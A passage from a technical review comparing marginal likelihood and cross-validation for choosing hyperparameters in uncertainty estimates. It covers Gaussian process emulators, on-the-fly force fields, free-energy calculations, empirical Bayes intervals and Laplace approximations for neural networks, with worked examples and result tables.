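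Over all 48 combinations, the likelihood ranked first on every score and generalised cross-validation ranked last. The likelihood also had the better coverage. Choosing hyperparameters by likelihood even gave lower squared error on new inputs than choosing them by leave-one-out squared error. Johnson and colleagues' result for small designs agrees. A plausible explanation is that, with 60 runs and eight or more hyperparameters, an optimiser can find settings that happen to give small leave-one-out errors. The log score then sets the scale from those same errors, so the error bars are too narrow.

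The theorem in favour of cross-validation applies when the kernel is fixed and wrong and only one number is estimated. In the benchmark, the regularity can adapt to the function, which removes most of the misspecification that gave cross-validation its advantage and leaves it with the disadvantage of a noisier estimate. Petit and colleagues recommend choosing ν by likelihood together with the other hyperparameters, from a list that includes at least 1/2, 3/2, 5/2, 7/2 and ∞. If ν must be fixed, they suggest 5/2 or 7/2, because underestimating the regularity reduces accuracy far more than overestimating it slightly. They also warn that a regularity that is too high tends to produce intervals that are too narrow, which matters for a system that must flag its own errors. In the table, moving from 5/2 to 7/2 barely changes the interval score but lowers the likelihood's coverage from 96.5% to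 92.7%.

Their recommendation applies to emulators with at least ten runs per input. With fewer runs or more hyperparameters, they expect that another approach, such as averaging over the hyperparameters, could help.

Even when the assumed smoothness is well chosen, an emulator's standard deviation can fail to show where its errors are large, and neither marginal likelihood nor cross-validation can detect this through average scores. Ginsbourger and Schärer fitted a Matérn emulator with ν = 5/2 to ten evenly spaced runs of a function that fluctuates on the left of its range, has a large bump in the middle and is nearly flat on the right. The emulator's standard deviation was much the same everywhere, but the actual errors were concentrated in the left half. The individual leave-one-out errors were mostly larger there too, although the one at the right-hand end was misleadingly large. Engineers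 who tune an emulator by likelihood can therefore still use its leave-one-out errors as a rough guide to where to run the simulation again, with little extra computation.

### When the runs all give the same output

Emulators can fail more severely when the outputs hardly vary. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, Karvonen and Oates (2022) consider noise-free data that differ from the emulator's prior mean by the same constant at every run, such as outputs that all equal 1 when the prior mean is zero. They prove that, with as few as two runs, the marginal likelihood for Matérn and similar kernels is then highest at an infinite length scale. In that limit, the emulator in this example predicts 1 everywhere with zero variance.

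If a simulator's outputs are all identical, maximizing the marginal likelihood makes the length scale grow without limit. As the length scale grows, the kernel matrix approaches a matrix of identical entries, and its log-determinant falls without limit, which raises the likelihood. The data-fit term normally stops this growth because nearly identical function values can't fit different outputs, but they can fit identical ones.

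A small difference between the outputs only partly restores the uncertainty. Suppose an emulator has the exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and a prior mean of zero, and two runs return 1 and 1 + δ, where δ is small. The likelihood is highest when the correlation between the two runs is about 1 − δ²/2, and the standard deviation midway between them is then about δ/2. At a point beyond either run by ten times the distance between them, the standard deviation is still only about 3.2δ, which is about 0.3 if the outputs are 1 and 1.1 and about 0.003 if they are 1 and 1.001. The error bars far from the data therefore depend almost entirely on a tiny difference between the two outputs. Statisticians call such a problem ill-posed, meaning that a slight change in the data can change the answer drastically.

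Cross-validation doesn't fix this. Karvonen and Oates prove the same result for the leave-one-out log score, and leave-one-out squared error is also minimised at an infinite length scale. Estimating the scale or the prior mean along with the length scale doesn't help either.

Identical outputs can realistically occur. Suppose a simulation reports the permanent damage to a bridge under a given load, which is zero until the load passes a threshold. If all 20 runs use loads below that threshold, the emulator predicts zero damage at every load, with no uncertainty. An operator who reruns the simulation only where the error bars are wide would never test the loads that damage the bridge. Karvonen and Oates give milder examples, such as emulating the difference between two computer models that disagree by a constant.

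Adding a noise term to the kernel matrix makes the problem well-posed, but the emulator no longer matches the simulator runs exactly, and the result depends heavily on the assumed noise level. In numerical experiments, a large enough noise level made the estimated length scale infinite again. A prior distribution on the length scale keeps the estimate finite, but the prior then determines its value. Others have used simpler methods. Petit and colleagues set upper limits on the length scales, mainly to keep the matrices invertible. Bachoc added a penalty on very large length scales to his cross-validation because they sometimes led to negative computed variances.

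Limiting the length scale is not enough if the analyst also estimates the prior mean. When the outputs are identical, the estimated mean fits every run exactly. Every error in the formula for a² is then zero, whether the predictions use the earlier runs or all the others, so the estimated scale is zero at any length scale. The emulator also needs a minimum scale, which has to come from the engineer's knowledge of how much the output could change, because the runs contain no information about it.

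## Molecular simulations: deciding when to trust an estimate

Chemists simulate a material by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step, and repeating this thousands or millions of times. Density-functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for solving the equations of quantum mechanics, gives good forces but can take a minute or more per step, even for a few dozen atoms. Many groups therefore fit a force field, a fast model that predicts the forces, to a limited set of DFT results. As with the emulators above, the practical problem is deciding when to go back to the slow calculation. The decision has to be automatic because the force field makes its predictions inside a running program.

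*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies of this approach and describes it as a loop. The current force field generates new arrangements of atoms, the software uses a score such as the model's uncertainty to select some of them, DFT calculates their forces, and the software refits the model. For force fields made for one material, the loop often cuts the number of DFT calculations about tenfold. But Chepkasov and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most, and that the selected data are not a representative sample of what the model will meet. Cross-validation on these data therefore measures performance on unusual cases, because the loop selected each held-out point for being unusual.

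### Learning forces during a simulation

*On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) presents FLARE, a system that runs this loop during the simulation. Its model is a Gaussian process in which the force on an atom is a sum of contributions from pairs and triples of nearby atoms. The model has five hyperparameters: an amplitude and a length scale for pairs, the same for triples, and a noise level σₙ. DFT results contain almost no random error, so σₙ mostly measures what the model can't represent, such as the influence of distant atoms.

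A run starts with one DFT calculation on the initial arrangement, and FLARE fits the model to the forces on some of the atoms. The model then predicts the force on every atom, with a standard deviation for each of the three force components. This standard deviation excludes the noise, so it reflects how far the atom's surroundings are from those in the training set. If every standard deviation is below a threshold, the program moves the atoms and predicts again. Otherwise, it runs DFT, adds the most uncertain atoms to the training set, and refits all five hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. The threshold is σₙ or 2σₙ, so it changes with every refit.

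As with flagging a fixed share, an error in the overall scale of the uncertainty does not affect these decisions, because doubling every standard deviation also doubles the threshold. Errors in the length scales or in the ratio of noise to amplitude still affect them.

In one test, 32 aluminium atoms began as a cold crystal, and the researchers melted it halfway through a 10-picosecond run. FLARE made fewer than 50 DFT calls in the solid, then a burst of them just after melting, and fewer than 100 in all. The noise estimate, σₙ, rose sharply in the liquid, and the threshold rose with it. This makes some sense, because more data would not remove error that comes from what the model can't represent. But it also means that FLARE tolerates larger errors in harder conditions, so an operator who needs a fixed accuracy has to monitor σₙ as well.

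In a one-nanosecond run of an aluminium crystal with a missing atom, FLARE made no DFT calls after about the first 400 picoseconds, and the whole run was over 300 times faster than using DFT at every step. A looser threshold reduces the number of DFT calls but makes FLARE slower to react. With the threshold at 2σₙ, it made its next DFT call about a picosecond after the researchers raised the temperature of a silver iodide crystal.

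Vandermause and colleagues also tested how the uncertainty behaves far from the data. They trained a model on an aluminium crystal with its atoms displaced by 5% of the lattice spacing, and tested it on displacements of up to 50%. The average standard deviation exceeded σₙ once the displacements were larger than those in training, which would have triggered a new calculation. Beyond about 20%, however, it levelled off near the limit set by the prior amplitude, while the true error kept growing. In the most distorted crystal, the average force was 57 times larger than in training. A standard deviation can therefore be large enough to trigger a calculation and still far too small as an estimate of the error.

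FLARE uses only the marginal likelihood, so these tests show that the marginal likelihood can work in this setting but not that it beats cross-validation. In benchmarks by Johnson and colleagues, leave-one-out cross-validation did worse when data were scarce. They suspect that it generally predicts less accurately because it omits only one point at a time.

### Averaging over hyperparameters

FLARE makes its predictions with the single best set of hyperparameters. Early in a simulation, when the training set holds only a few atoms, many other settings fit almost as well and predict different forces. The alternative is to average over the settings. Each setting θ gets a weight, which is its prior plausibility (the hyperprior) multiplied by the marginal likelihood, and the final prediction is the weighted average. Its variance has two parts:

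Var(f) = average over θ of Var(f | θ) + variance over θ of the mean of f given θ

Suppose two settings are equally plausible, and one predicts 10 while the other predicts 14, each with a standard deviation of 2. The average of the two variances is 4 and the variance of the two means is also 4, so averaging over the settings gives a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.8. Choosing either setting alone gives 2.

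With several continuous hyperparameters, software approximates the average by a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their weights. The analyst can base these weights on the leave-one-out pseudo-likelihood instead of the marginal likelihood. The logarithm of the pseudo-likelihood is the sum of the observations' leave-one-out log scores. It is not the probability of the data, because each observation is used both as a target and as evidence for predicting the others. Statisticians therefore call the resulting distribution over settings a generalised posterior.

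The two weightings can differ greatly. In the earlier example with two observations, a prior variance of 10,000 is about 1/30 as plausible as one of 4 under the marginal likelihood, but 98% as plausible under the leave-one-out pseudo-likelihood. Under leave-one-out, the data can therefore have so little effect on the amplitude that the hyperprior determines it.

### A peptide at a membrane

Skorna, Gottfried and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, compared the two weightings on a simulation of R9, a peptide of nine arginine units, next to a lipid membrane. Biologists want to know how such peptides get into cells. The aim is to estimate the free energy at each distance from the membrane's centre. The peptide's chance of being at a given distance falls exponentially as the free energy rises, so the height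 of the free-energy barrier largely determines how often the peptide crosses the membrane.

An ordinary simulation almost never visits the high parts of the barrier, so umbrella sampling uses a simulated spring to hold the peptide near one position after another. The data came from 25 such positions, called windows, each simulated for about 500 nanoseconds. Each window gives a histogram of the peptide's positions and an average force on the spring. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel combines these into one free-energy curve. Its hyperparameters are a length scale, an amplitude and two noise levels.

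Skorna and colleagues then removed data in stages. They kept 3 to 25 windows and 4% to 100% of each trajectory, with ten levels of each, and repeated all 100 combinations with five different choices of windows. They measured error against the curve that a standard method produces from all the data.

The common alternatives estimated uncertainty poorly. Dividing each trajectory into blocks and comparing them gave standard deviations of up to 265 kJ/mol when there was little data. These stayed large after the curve had become accurate, then fell almost to zero. A Gaussian process with hyperparameters fixed in advance gave a standard deviation between 8.3 and 9.2 kJ/mol regardless of the amount of data.

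The marginal likelihood and the pseudo-likelihood gave similar curves but different error bars. The pseudo-likelihood's error bars followed the actual error more consistently as the researchers removed data. The marginal likelihood's uncertainty increased as data were added, even though the error was falling. The comparison is based on maps of average error and average standard deviation. All 100 combinations reuse the same 25 windows, so they are far from 100 independent tests.

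An uncertainty estimate can also follow the error without matching its size. The table gives several results for the recommended method, which averages over hyperparameters with the pseudo-likelihood. The last two rows come from a different simulation, of a phenol molecule and a membrane.

| Data | Actual error (kJ/mol) | Average reported standard deviation (kJ/mol) | Error ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
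| Peptide, 7 windows, 25% of each trajectory | 17.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Peptide, test of the noise model | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Phenol, 1% of the trajectory | 10.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Phenol, whole trajectory | 1.6 | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

For phenol, the correlation between reported uncertainty and error was 0.95 across trajectory lengths, but with the least data the error was three times the reported standard deviation. Skorna and colleagues take 5 kJ/mol as the threshold for chemical accuracy. A program that stopped sampling once the average standard deviation fell below that threshold would have accepted both poor results in the table. With seven windows, the estimated barrier was about 37 kJ/mol, compared to 49 kJ/mol when all the data were used. At body temperature, that difference changes the crossing rate roughly a hundredfold.

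Skorna and colleagues explain that the marginal likelihood favours settings that account for all the data together, while leave-one-out favours settings that predict omitted observations, and that uncertainty is about prediction. This is reasonable, but the omitted observation is usually a single histogram bin, and its neighbours from the same window stay in the training set. The score therefore mainly tests how well the model fills in a missing bin, whereas with seven windows the hard part is predicting the gaps between them. Leaving out whole windows would test that directly.

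The explanation also doesn't account for the growth of the marginal likelihood's error bars. The hyperprior on the amplitude may be part of the reason. It puts 95% of its weight between 1.0 and 7.2 kJ/mol, although the barrier is about 49 kJ/mol high. In the noise test, the best-fitting amplitude was 7.5 kJ/mol, just above that range. The marginal likelihood is sensitive to the amplitude, so as data accumulate it may push the amplitude up towards the real size of the curve, which widens the error bars in the gaps. The pseudo-likelihood would leave the amplitude closer to the hyperprior. If so, the error bars grow partly because the hyperprior was too narrow. Skorna and colleagues varied the hyperprior on the length scale but not the one on the amplitude, so their results can't test this.

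Taking the noise levels from the simulation's statistics instead of inferring them raised the error from 1.6 to 9.2 kJ/mol. The model could then account for misfit only through implausibly short length scales, down to 0.01 nanometres.

### Argon, where the choice hardly mattered

Shanks, Simmons and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for a force field in *Uncertainty quantification design principles for machine learning interatomic potentials*. Shanks is also the corresponding author of the peptide study. In July 2026, Skorna and colleagues cited a 2022 version of the argon work, which had a different title, as earlier evidence that leave-one-out improves uncertainty estimates. In the revised version, dated 18 September 2026, the choice of criterion made little difference.

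The data were the energies of 41 pairs and 1,880 triples of argon atoms, calculated with a quantum method more accurate than DFT. The models trained on between 20 and 100 of these arrangements and predicted the other 1,821. The models' prior mean was a standard formula for the attraction and repulsion between two atoms, so the Gaussian process only had to learn corrections to it.

With hyperparameters averaged under each criterion, the models had nearly the same typical error, coverage and continuous ranked probability score, which measures both accuracy and whether the error bars are the right size. Leave-one-out was slightly better. The comparison used only energies, because each arrangement has one energy but many force components, so with forces it is unclear what counts as one observation to leave out.

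Leave-one-out did not help with argon, as it should have if it were better simply because uncertainty is about prediction. But the argon model was much closer to correct, and leave-one-out's theoretical advantage over the marginal likelihood appears when the kernel is wrong. The formula in the prior mean supplied most of the physics. With 20 training arrangements and a squared-exponential kernel, adding it cut the error from 3.22 to 0.74 meV per atom. The argon energies also had no sampling noise, while neighbouring histogram bins in the peptide data came from the same short stretch of simulation. The results don't strictly conflict, because the argon comparison of criteria did not report how well uncertainty ranked the errors, which is closer to what the peptide study examined.

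### What fixing the hyperparameters costs

The argon study found a much larger effect from averaging. Shanks and colleagues compared three treatments by the rank correlation between reported uncertainty and actual error, which is 1 if error always rises with reported uncertainty. Averaging over sampled hyperparameters gave 0.50. Using the single most plausible setting gave −0.44, so a program that sent the most uncertain arrangements for quantum calculation would have tended to choose ones the model already predicted well.

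Fixing the hyperparameters did cut the typical error by a factor of about 2.5, and it made the uncertainties less inflated. Intervals of one standard deviation, which should cover 68% of cases, covered 85% with fixed hyperparameters, while the averaged model's intervals covered nearly all cases in most of the tests. Averaging therefore suits a program that flags a fixed share of cases, but it would lead a program with a fixed tolerance for uncertainty to request many unnecessary calculations.

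The third treatment, a Laplace approximation, is a form of averaging that takes less computation. It replaces the distribution over hyperparameters with a Gaussian centred on its peak, and it gave a rank correlation of 0.57. Building the Gaussian on the hyperparameters themselves instead of their logarithms, with a numerical estimate of the curvature, lowered the correlation to 0.39.

Many force fields are neural networks, and their users often estimate uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. On argon, one-standard-deviation intervals from a committee of four such networks covered only 38% of test energies. Chepkasov and colleagues also report that, in several recent comparisons, committee disagreement was only weakly related to the true error.

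Fixing the hyperparameters did less harm in the peptide study. The single best setting gave standard deviations about 18% lower on average than sampling did. If the sampled error bars were right, nominal 95% intervals from the single setting would contain the true value about 89% of the time. The sampled error bars were also too narrow in the sparse cases above, because averaging accounts only for uncertainty about the hyperparameters of the chosen model, not for the possibility that the whole family of models is wrong.

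The problem can be far worse when the analyst estimates a whole prior distribution instead of a few numbers. Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026) measured this for economic mobility rather than molecules in *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*. The Opportunity Atlas estimates how children from each American census tract fare as adults and reports standard errors. The study covered 10,056 tracts for one outcome, the chance that a Black child from a lower-income family reaches the top fifth of family incomes. An empirical Bayes method uses all the tracts to estimate how true mobility varies, then pulls each noisy estimate towards what is typical for tracts with similar standard errors.

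A plug-in method treats the estimated distribution of mobility as if it were known, while the fully Bayesian method averages over plausible distributions. For each of fifteen outcomes from the Atlas, the researchers simulated 500 data sets in which the true values were known. Nominal 95% plug-in intervals covered between 50.2% and 88.6% of the true values, depending on the outcome. The fully Bayesian intervals covered between 94.5% and 98.4%, and were typically only 10% to 20% wider. The two methods' point estimates were almost equally accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the plug-in intervals' poor coverage.

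The difference between the methods can affect real choices. For one tract in New Jersey and one in California, both methods favoured the California tract as having higher mobility, but the plug-in odds were 128 to 1 and the fully Bayesian odds were 12 to 1.

Width explains only part of the gap in coverage. For the outcome where the plug-in intervals had 50.2% coverage, the fully Bayesian intervals were 1.54 times as wide and had 98.4% coverage. With Gaussian errors, widening the plug-in intervals by that factor would raise their coverage only to about 70%. The rest of the gap is probably because the plug-in estimate puts all its probability on a small number of separate values, so the ends of each interval have to fall on those values. The developer of the plug-in method recommends it for point estimates, not for intervals.

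Other plug-in methods can do much better. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Xie, 2026) also uses plug-in intervals, but estimates their ends with a smooth method. In simulations, these intervals stayed close to nominal coverage even in small samples, although in theory their coverage error shrinks only logarithmically as data accumulate. Plug-in intervals that assumed a Gaussian prior could have coverage far below nominal when the true distribution was not Gaussian.

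A Gaussian process with four or five hyperparameters has much less to estimate than a distribution, so the peptide study's 18% is a better guide to the usual size of the effect than the census results. For a trigger that runs on little data, averaging over hyperparameter settings is still worthwhile when each new simulation takes hours, because sampling the settings took negligible time compared with the peptide simulations. With thousands of training points or many more hyperparameters, the sampling time would no longer be negligible, since each sampled setting requires factorising the covariance matrix again.

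## Neural networks with a Laplace approximation

Averaging over hyperparameter settings takes little compute when a model has four or five hyperparameters and a formula for its marginal likelihood. Neural networks have no such formula. A network has from a few hundred to many billions of parameters, called weights, and its outputs depend on them in such a complicated way that nobody can average over all possible weights exactly, even with every hyperparameter fixed. The usual shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution over the weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained ones. It gives an error bar for each output and an estimate of the marginal likelihood. Both depend on the prior precision, which is the inverse variance of the prior on the weights.

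### The evidence around one peak

Suppose a network has P weights, listed in w, and each has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision τ. Training with a matching penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, looks for the weights w* at which the likelihood times the prior is highest. Near such a peak, the logarithm of that product has the shape of an upturned bowl:

log p(y, w) ≈ log p(y, w*) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

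H is the P × P matrix of curvatures at the peak. The exponential of the right-hand side is a Gaussian curve in w, and the volume under it has a known formula, so the integral over all weights gives

log p(y) ≈ log p(y | w*) + log p(w*) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log |H|

H is the sum of τI, which comes from the prior, and a matrix A, which comes from the data. Let a₁, …, a_P be the curvatures of A along its P perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Writing out the prior density then simplifies the estimate to

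log p(y) ≈ log p(y | w*) − (τ/2)‖w*‖² − ½ Σ log(1 + aᵢ/τ)

The last term is the Occam factor again. Along direction i, the prior has standard deviation 1/√τ and the fitted distribution has 1/√(aᵢ + τ). The term sums the logarithm of their ratio over all directions.

### MacKay's update for the precision

A small τ makes the penalty on large weights negligible but increases the Occam penalty. David MacKay worked out the balance for neural networks in 1992. Setting the slope with respect to τ to zero, with the weights and curvatures held fixed, gives

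new τ = γ / ‖w*‖², where γ = Σ aᵢ / (aᵢ + τ)

Each term of γ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the data constrain that direction much more tightly than the prior does, and close to 0 if only the prior constrains it, so γ counts the well-determined parameters. The update sets the prior variance to the squared length of the weights divided by γ.

Suppose three weights have curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1, and the prior precision is 1. Dividing each curvature by the sum of that curvature and the precision gives 0.990, 0.909 and 0.091, so the data determine about 1.99 parameters. If the squared length of the weights is 2, the new precision is 1.99/2, or about 1.0, which matches the old value. If the squared length is 0.5, the weights are smaller than expected under the prior, and the precision rises to about 4.

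That change affects some error bars far more than others. In the linearised version, which treats the network as linear in its weights near w*, the variance of an output at input x is j(x)ᵀ(A + τI)⁻¹j(x), where j(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. Suppose one output depends only on the direction with curvature 100 and another only on the direction with curvature 0.1. Raising τ from 1 to 4 barely changes the first standard deviation, from 0.100 to 0.098, but cuts the second from 0.95 to 0.49. The precision therefore matters most for outputs that the training data leave uncertain, which are the ones an operator wants to flag.

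MacKay's procedure retrains the network with the new precision and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Retraining now takes too much computation for most networks, so modern users typically tune the precision once, after training, without retraining the weights, according to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022). *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) provided a widely used software package for the method, and Lotfi and colleagues list it among the studies that tune the prior using the gradient of the marginal likelihood.

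### Weights that are not at a peak

The derivation assumes that a quadratic approximates the log posterior well and that only one peak matters. Most importantly, it assumes that w* is a peak. If the gradient g at w* is not zero, the estimate of the log marginal likelihood omits the term ½gᵀH⁻¹g, which can be large when g points along directions of low curvature.

Modern training rarely reaches a peak, because it adjusts the weights using small random batches of data and often ends when the error on a validation set stops falling. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, and Antorán and colleagues prove that these networks have no peak. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by any positive number leaves every output unchanged, so shrinking them always lowers the penalty without changing the fit.

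The arbitrary size of normalised weights can still affect the error bars. Take a network with one normalised weight, with value 1 and curvature 100, and one ordinary weight, with value 1 and curvature 0.1. With these values held fixed, repeating MacKay's update until it converges gives a shared prior precision of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for the ordinary weight. If the normalised weight is 10 instead, the network makes the same predictions, but that weight's curvature falls to 1, the shared precision falls to 0.018, and the ordinary weight's standard deviation rises to 2.9. With a separate precision for each weight, the ordinary weight's standard deviation is 1.6 in both cases. Antorán and colleagues prove the general result and recommend a separate precision for each normalised group of weights.

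They handle the missing peak by using the linearised network, whose training loss has a single minimum under the usual loss functions. They find that minimum and the best precision together, use the precision for the error bars, and keep the original network's predictions. Every method in the comparison therefore makes the same central predictions, and any difference in NLL comes from the uncertainty. The table gives the test NLL when each network has a single shared precision (lower is better).

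| Network and task | Evidence at the trained weights | Evidence at the linear model's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, handwritten digits as sets of points | 0.310 | 0.162 |
| Small residual network, handwritten digits | 0.252 | 0.017 |
| Residual network with 23 million weights, photographs | 0.570 | 0.190 |
| The same without normalisation layers | 0.412 | 0.249 |

Both columns use the marginal likelihood, so the gap between them comes from the approximation and is not evidence against the criterion. In a toy regression, the faulty estimate made the error bars wider than the spread of the data. Training for longer did not help, because the two versions' predictions moved further apart as training continued. For the transformer, giving each layer its own precision was enough to bring the faulty version down to 0.162 as well.

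### Tuning while the network trains

Before that diagnosis, *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a way to avoid retraining. Its algorithm alternates between ordinary training and hyperparameter updates. In the larger experiments, it estimates the curvature every five or ten passes through the data, then takes 100 gradient steps to increase the Laplace evidence. It can tune a separate precision for every layer, about 400 hyperparameters in one residual network, in roughly twice the usual training time. A search with a validation set could try only two settings in that time.

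It is surprising that this works, because the weights are not at a peak halfway through training. When Immer and colleagues added the missing slope term, the results got worse. Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023) offered an explanation in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*. The estimate without the slope term is a lower bound on the exact evidence of the linearised network. The bound becomes exact if training ends with the weights at a peak for the current precision and the precision maximising the evidence for those weights. MacKay's retraining procedure stops under the same conditions. The looser bound also leads to smaller hyperparameter steps, which makes training more stable.

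In their experiments, small networks whose hyperparameters were tuned during training came close to such a point, while networks with fixed hyperparameters did not. This reconciles the two sets of results, because the faulty estimate causes problems when it is applied once to weights that training has already left off-peak. But Lin and colleagues also found that the evidence reached its maximum very early, before the test error reached its minimum. This is a reason to doubt Immer and colleagues' suggestion of using the evidence to decide when to stop training.

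#### Small regression problems

Immer and colleagues compared their method with cross-validation on eight standard regression data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. The cross-validated results came from an earlier study, which held out 10% of the training data and ran a grid search. The table gives the test NLL. "Weights only" predictions use the trained weights and a fixed noise level, while "Laplace" predictions also include uncertainty about the weights. The marginal-likelihood columns use the full curvature matrix, with the standard generalised Gauss–Newton approximation.

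| Data set | Cross-validation, weights only | Marginal likelihood, weights only | Cross-validation, Laplace | Marginal likelihood, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.71 | 2.69 | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| Concrete | 3.17 | 3.06 | 3.05 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Kin8nm | −1.09 | −1.14 | −1.23 | −1.14 |
| Naval | −5.75 | −6.93 | −6.40 | −6.61 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
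| Wine | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Yacht | 2.30 | 5.89 | 1.01 | 3.51 |

Immer and colleagues conclude that their method matches or beats cross-validation on six of the eight datasets, even when it uses only the trained weights. When both methods make predictions the same way, the marginal likelihood wins on seven of the eight with trained weights only, but each method wins on four with Laplace predictions. The Laplace comparison matters more for flagging doubtful cases, because a network that uses only its trained weights and one noise level has the same error bar for every input and so can't pick those cases out, however good its average NLL.

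The marginal likelihood also did poorly on yacht, the smallest data set, giving an NLL of 3.51 with Laplace predictions against 1.01 for cross-validation. A cruder approximation to the curvature, which treats each layer separately, reduced the NLL to 1.48. Since the more complete calculation gave the worse result, the curvature approximation may not be the only problem.

Lin and colleagues used five of these data sets. Tuning during training had the best test log-likelihood or came a close second on each, while networks that stopped training on a validation set were competitive only on yacht. The gain came mostly from more accurate predictions, so it is stronger evidence that tuning improves the fit than that it improves the error bars. The validation-stopped networks also had their precision set by the marginal likelihood after training, so the experiment compared two training procedures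 rather than the two criteria.

Immer and colleagues found no clear winner on eight small classification problems. On a digit-recognition problem, networks tuned by the marginal likelihood had an ECE of 0.06 with the trained weights alone and 0.20 after averaging over the weights, although accuracy stayed at about 97%. The averaged predictions were far too uncertain. Their ECE was nearly as bad, at 0.17, when the precision was set by cross-validation, which is a reason for caution about the Laplace approximation itself.

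#### Photographs and unfamiliar inputs

The most quoted results are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Immer and colleagues trained a residual network, a network with shortcuts between layers, and measured how well its uncertainty separated these photographs from pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

| Training | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC, house numbers |
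|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Standard settings | 83.7% | 1.06 | 0.127 | 0.81 |
| Plain | Marginal likelihood | 85.8% | 0.46 | 0.048 | 0.90 |
| Augmented | Standard settings | 91.4% | 0.58 | 0.069 | 0.90 |
| Augmented | Marginal likelihood | 91.2% | 0.38 | 0.054 | 0.90 |

With plain training the improvement is large, but the baseline used published default settings that nobody had cross-validated for this task, so the table shows that tuning is better than not tuning. With augmentation, which most engineers would use, the marginal likelihood still improves the NLL and ECE, but its advantage in detecting house numbers disappears, so an operator who flags a fixed share of inputs would have gained nothing from it.

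The comparison with cross-validated precisions is closer. For a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the NLL was 0.68 with cross-validation and 0.60 or 0.64 with the marginal likelihood, depending on the curvature approximation. For a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, the better criterion depended on the approximation. The NLL was 0.35 with cross-validation, compared with 0.31 for the marginal likelihood with layer-by-layer curvature and 0.40 for the marginal likelihood with an approximation that ignores all interactions between weights.

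### Comparing architectures

Immer and colleagues also used the evidence to choose between networks of different sizes and designs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with about 40 models each, the rank correlation between the evidence and test accuracy was 0.97. On the clothing pictures it was 0.69. The model with the highest evidence on those pictures had 2,296 weights and 89.8% accuracy, while the most accurate model had 1.6 million weights and 93.4% accuracy.

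Lotfi and colleagues used the same set-up with 25 networks, but fixed the prior precision at 100, 0.1 or 0.001 instead of tuning it. With a precision of 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. The correlation between evidence and accuracy became increasingly negative as the precision fell, although accuracy hardly changed. Tuning one shared precision gave a positive correlation over all the networks but a negative one among the plain convolutional networks. Tuning a separate precision for each layer gave the most reliable ranking. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can say in advance how many precisions are enough.

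The formula for the evidence shows why the prior precision τ matters so much. Along a direction with curvature well above 100, lowering τ from 100 to 0.001 raises the Occam penalty by ½ log(100,000), or about 5.8. If a network has 1,000 more such directions than its rival, its log evidence falls by an extra 5,800, or 0.12 for each of the 50,000 training photographs. On CIFAR-10, the gap between Immer and colleagues' best and worst residual networks is only 0.21 per photograph. A vague prior can therefore reverse a ranking without changing any prediction much, as with the polynomials. This part of the failure comes from the criterion itself and would remain even if the integral were computed exactly.

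Another part of the error comes from counting only one peak. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with observations whose mean is sin(w), where w has a uniform prior between −α and α. Because the sine repeats, a prior that covers ten periods contains ten times as many equally good values of w as one that covers a single period, but gives each a tenth of the density, so the true marginal likelihood is the same for both. The Laplace estimate counts only one peak, so it is ten times smaller for the wider prior, and an analyst who trusted it would make the prior needlessly narrow.

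Renumbering the 50 hidden units in the regression networks above doesn't change their outputs, so each posterior peak has up to 50! ≈ 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent copies. Counting these copies adds at most 148 to the log marginal likelihood, whatever the prior precision τ, so it hardly matters for tuning τ. It can matter when comparing a network of 50 units with one of 100. Peaks that give different predictions are harder to account for, because τ affects how many of them contribute significantly to the marginal likelihood.

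The conditional marginal likelihood, which scores some of the data after the model has learned from the rest, did better here, correlating positively with accuracy at every fixed precision. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident, and the correlation improved once Lotfi and colleagues corrected the networks' confidence by temperature scaling. These experiments mostly measure accuracy, so they are weaker evidence about which criterion gives better error bars.

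### When the weights are hyperparameters

In deep kernel learning, a neural network turns each input into a short list of features, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them. The network's weights become hyperparameters of the kernel, and practitioners usually tune thousands or more of them by the marginal likelihood. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) lists uses from materials science to autonomous vehicles and notes that the method is attractive because it gives an uncertainty estimate from a single run of the network.

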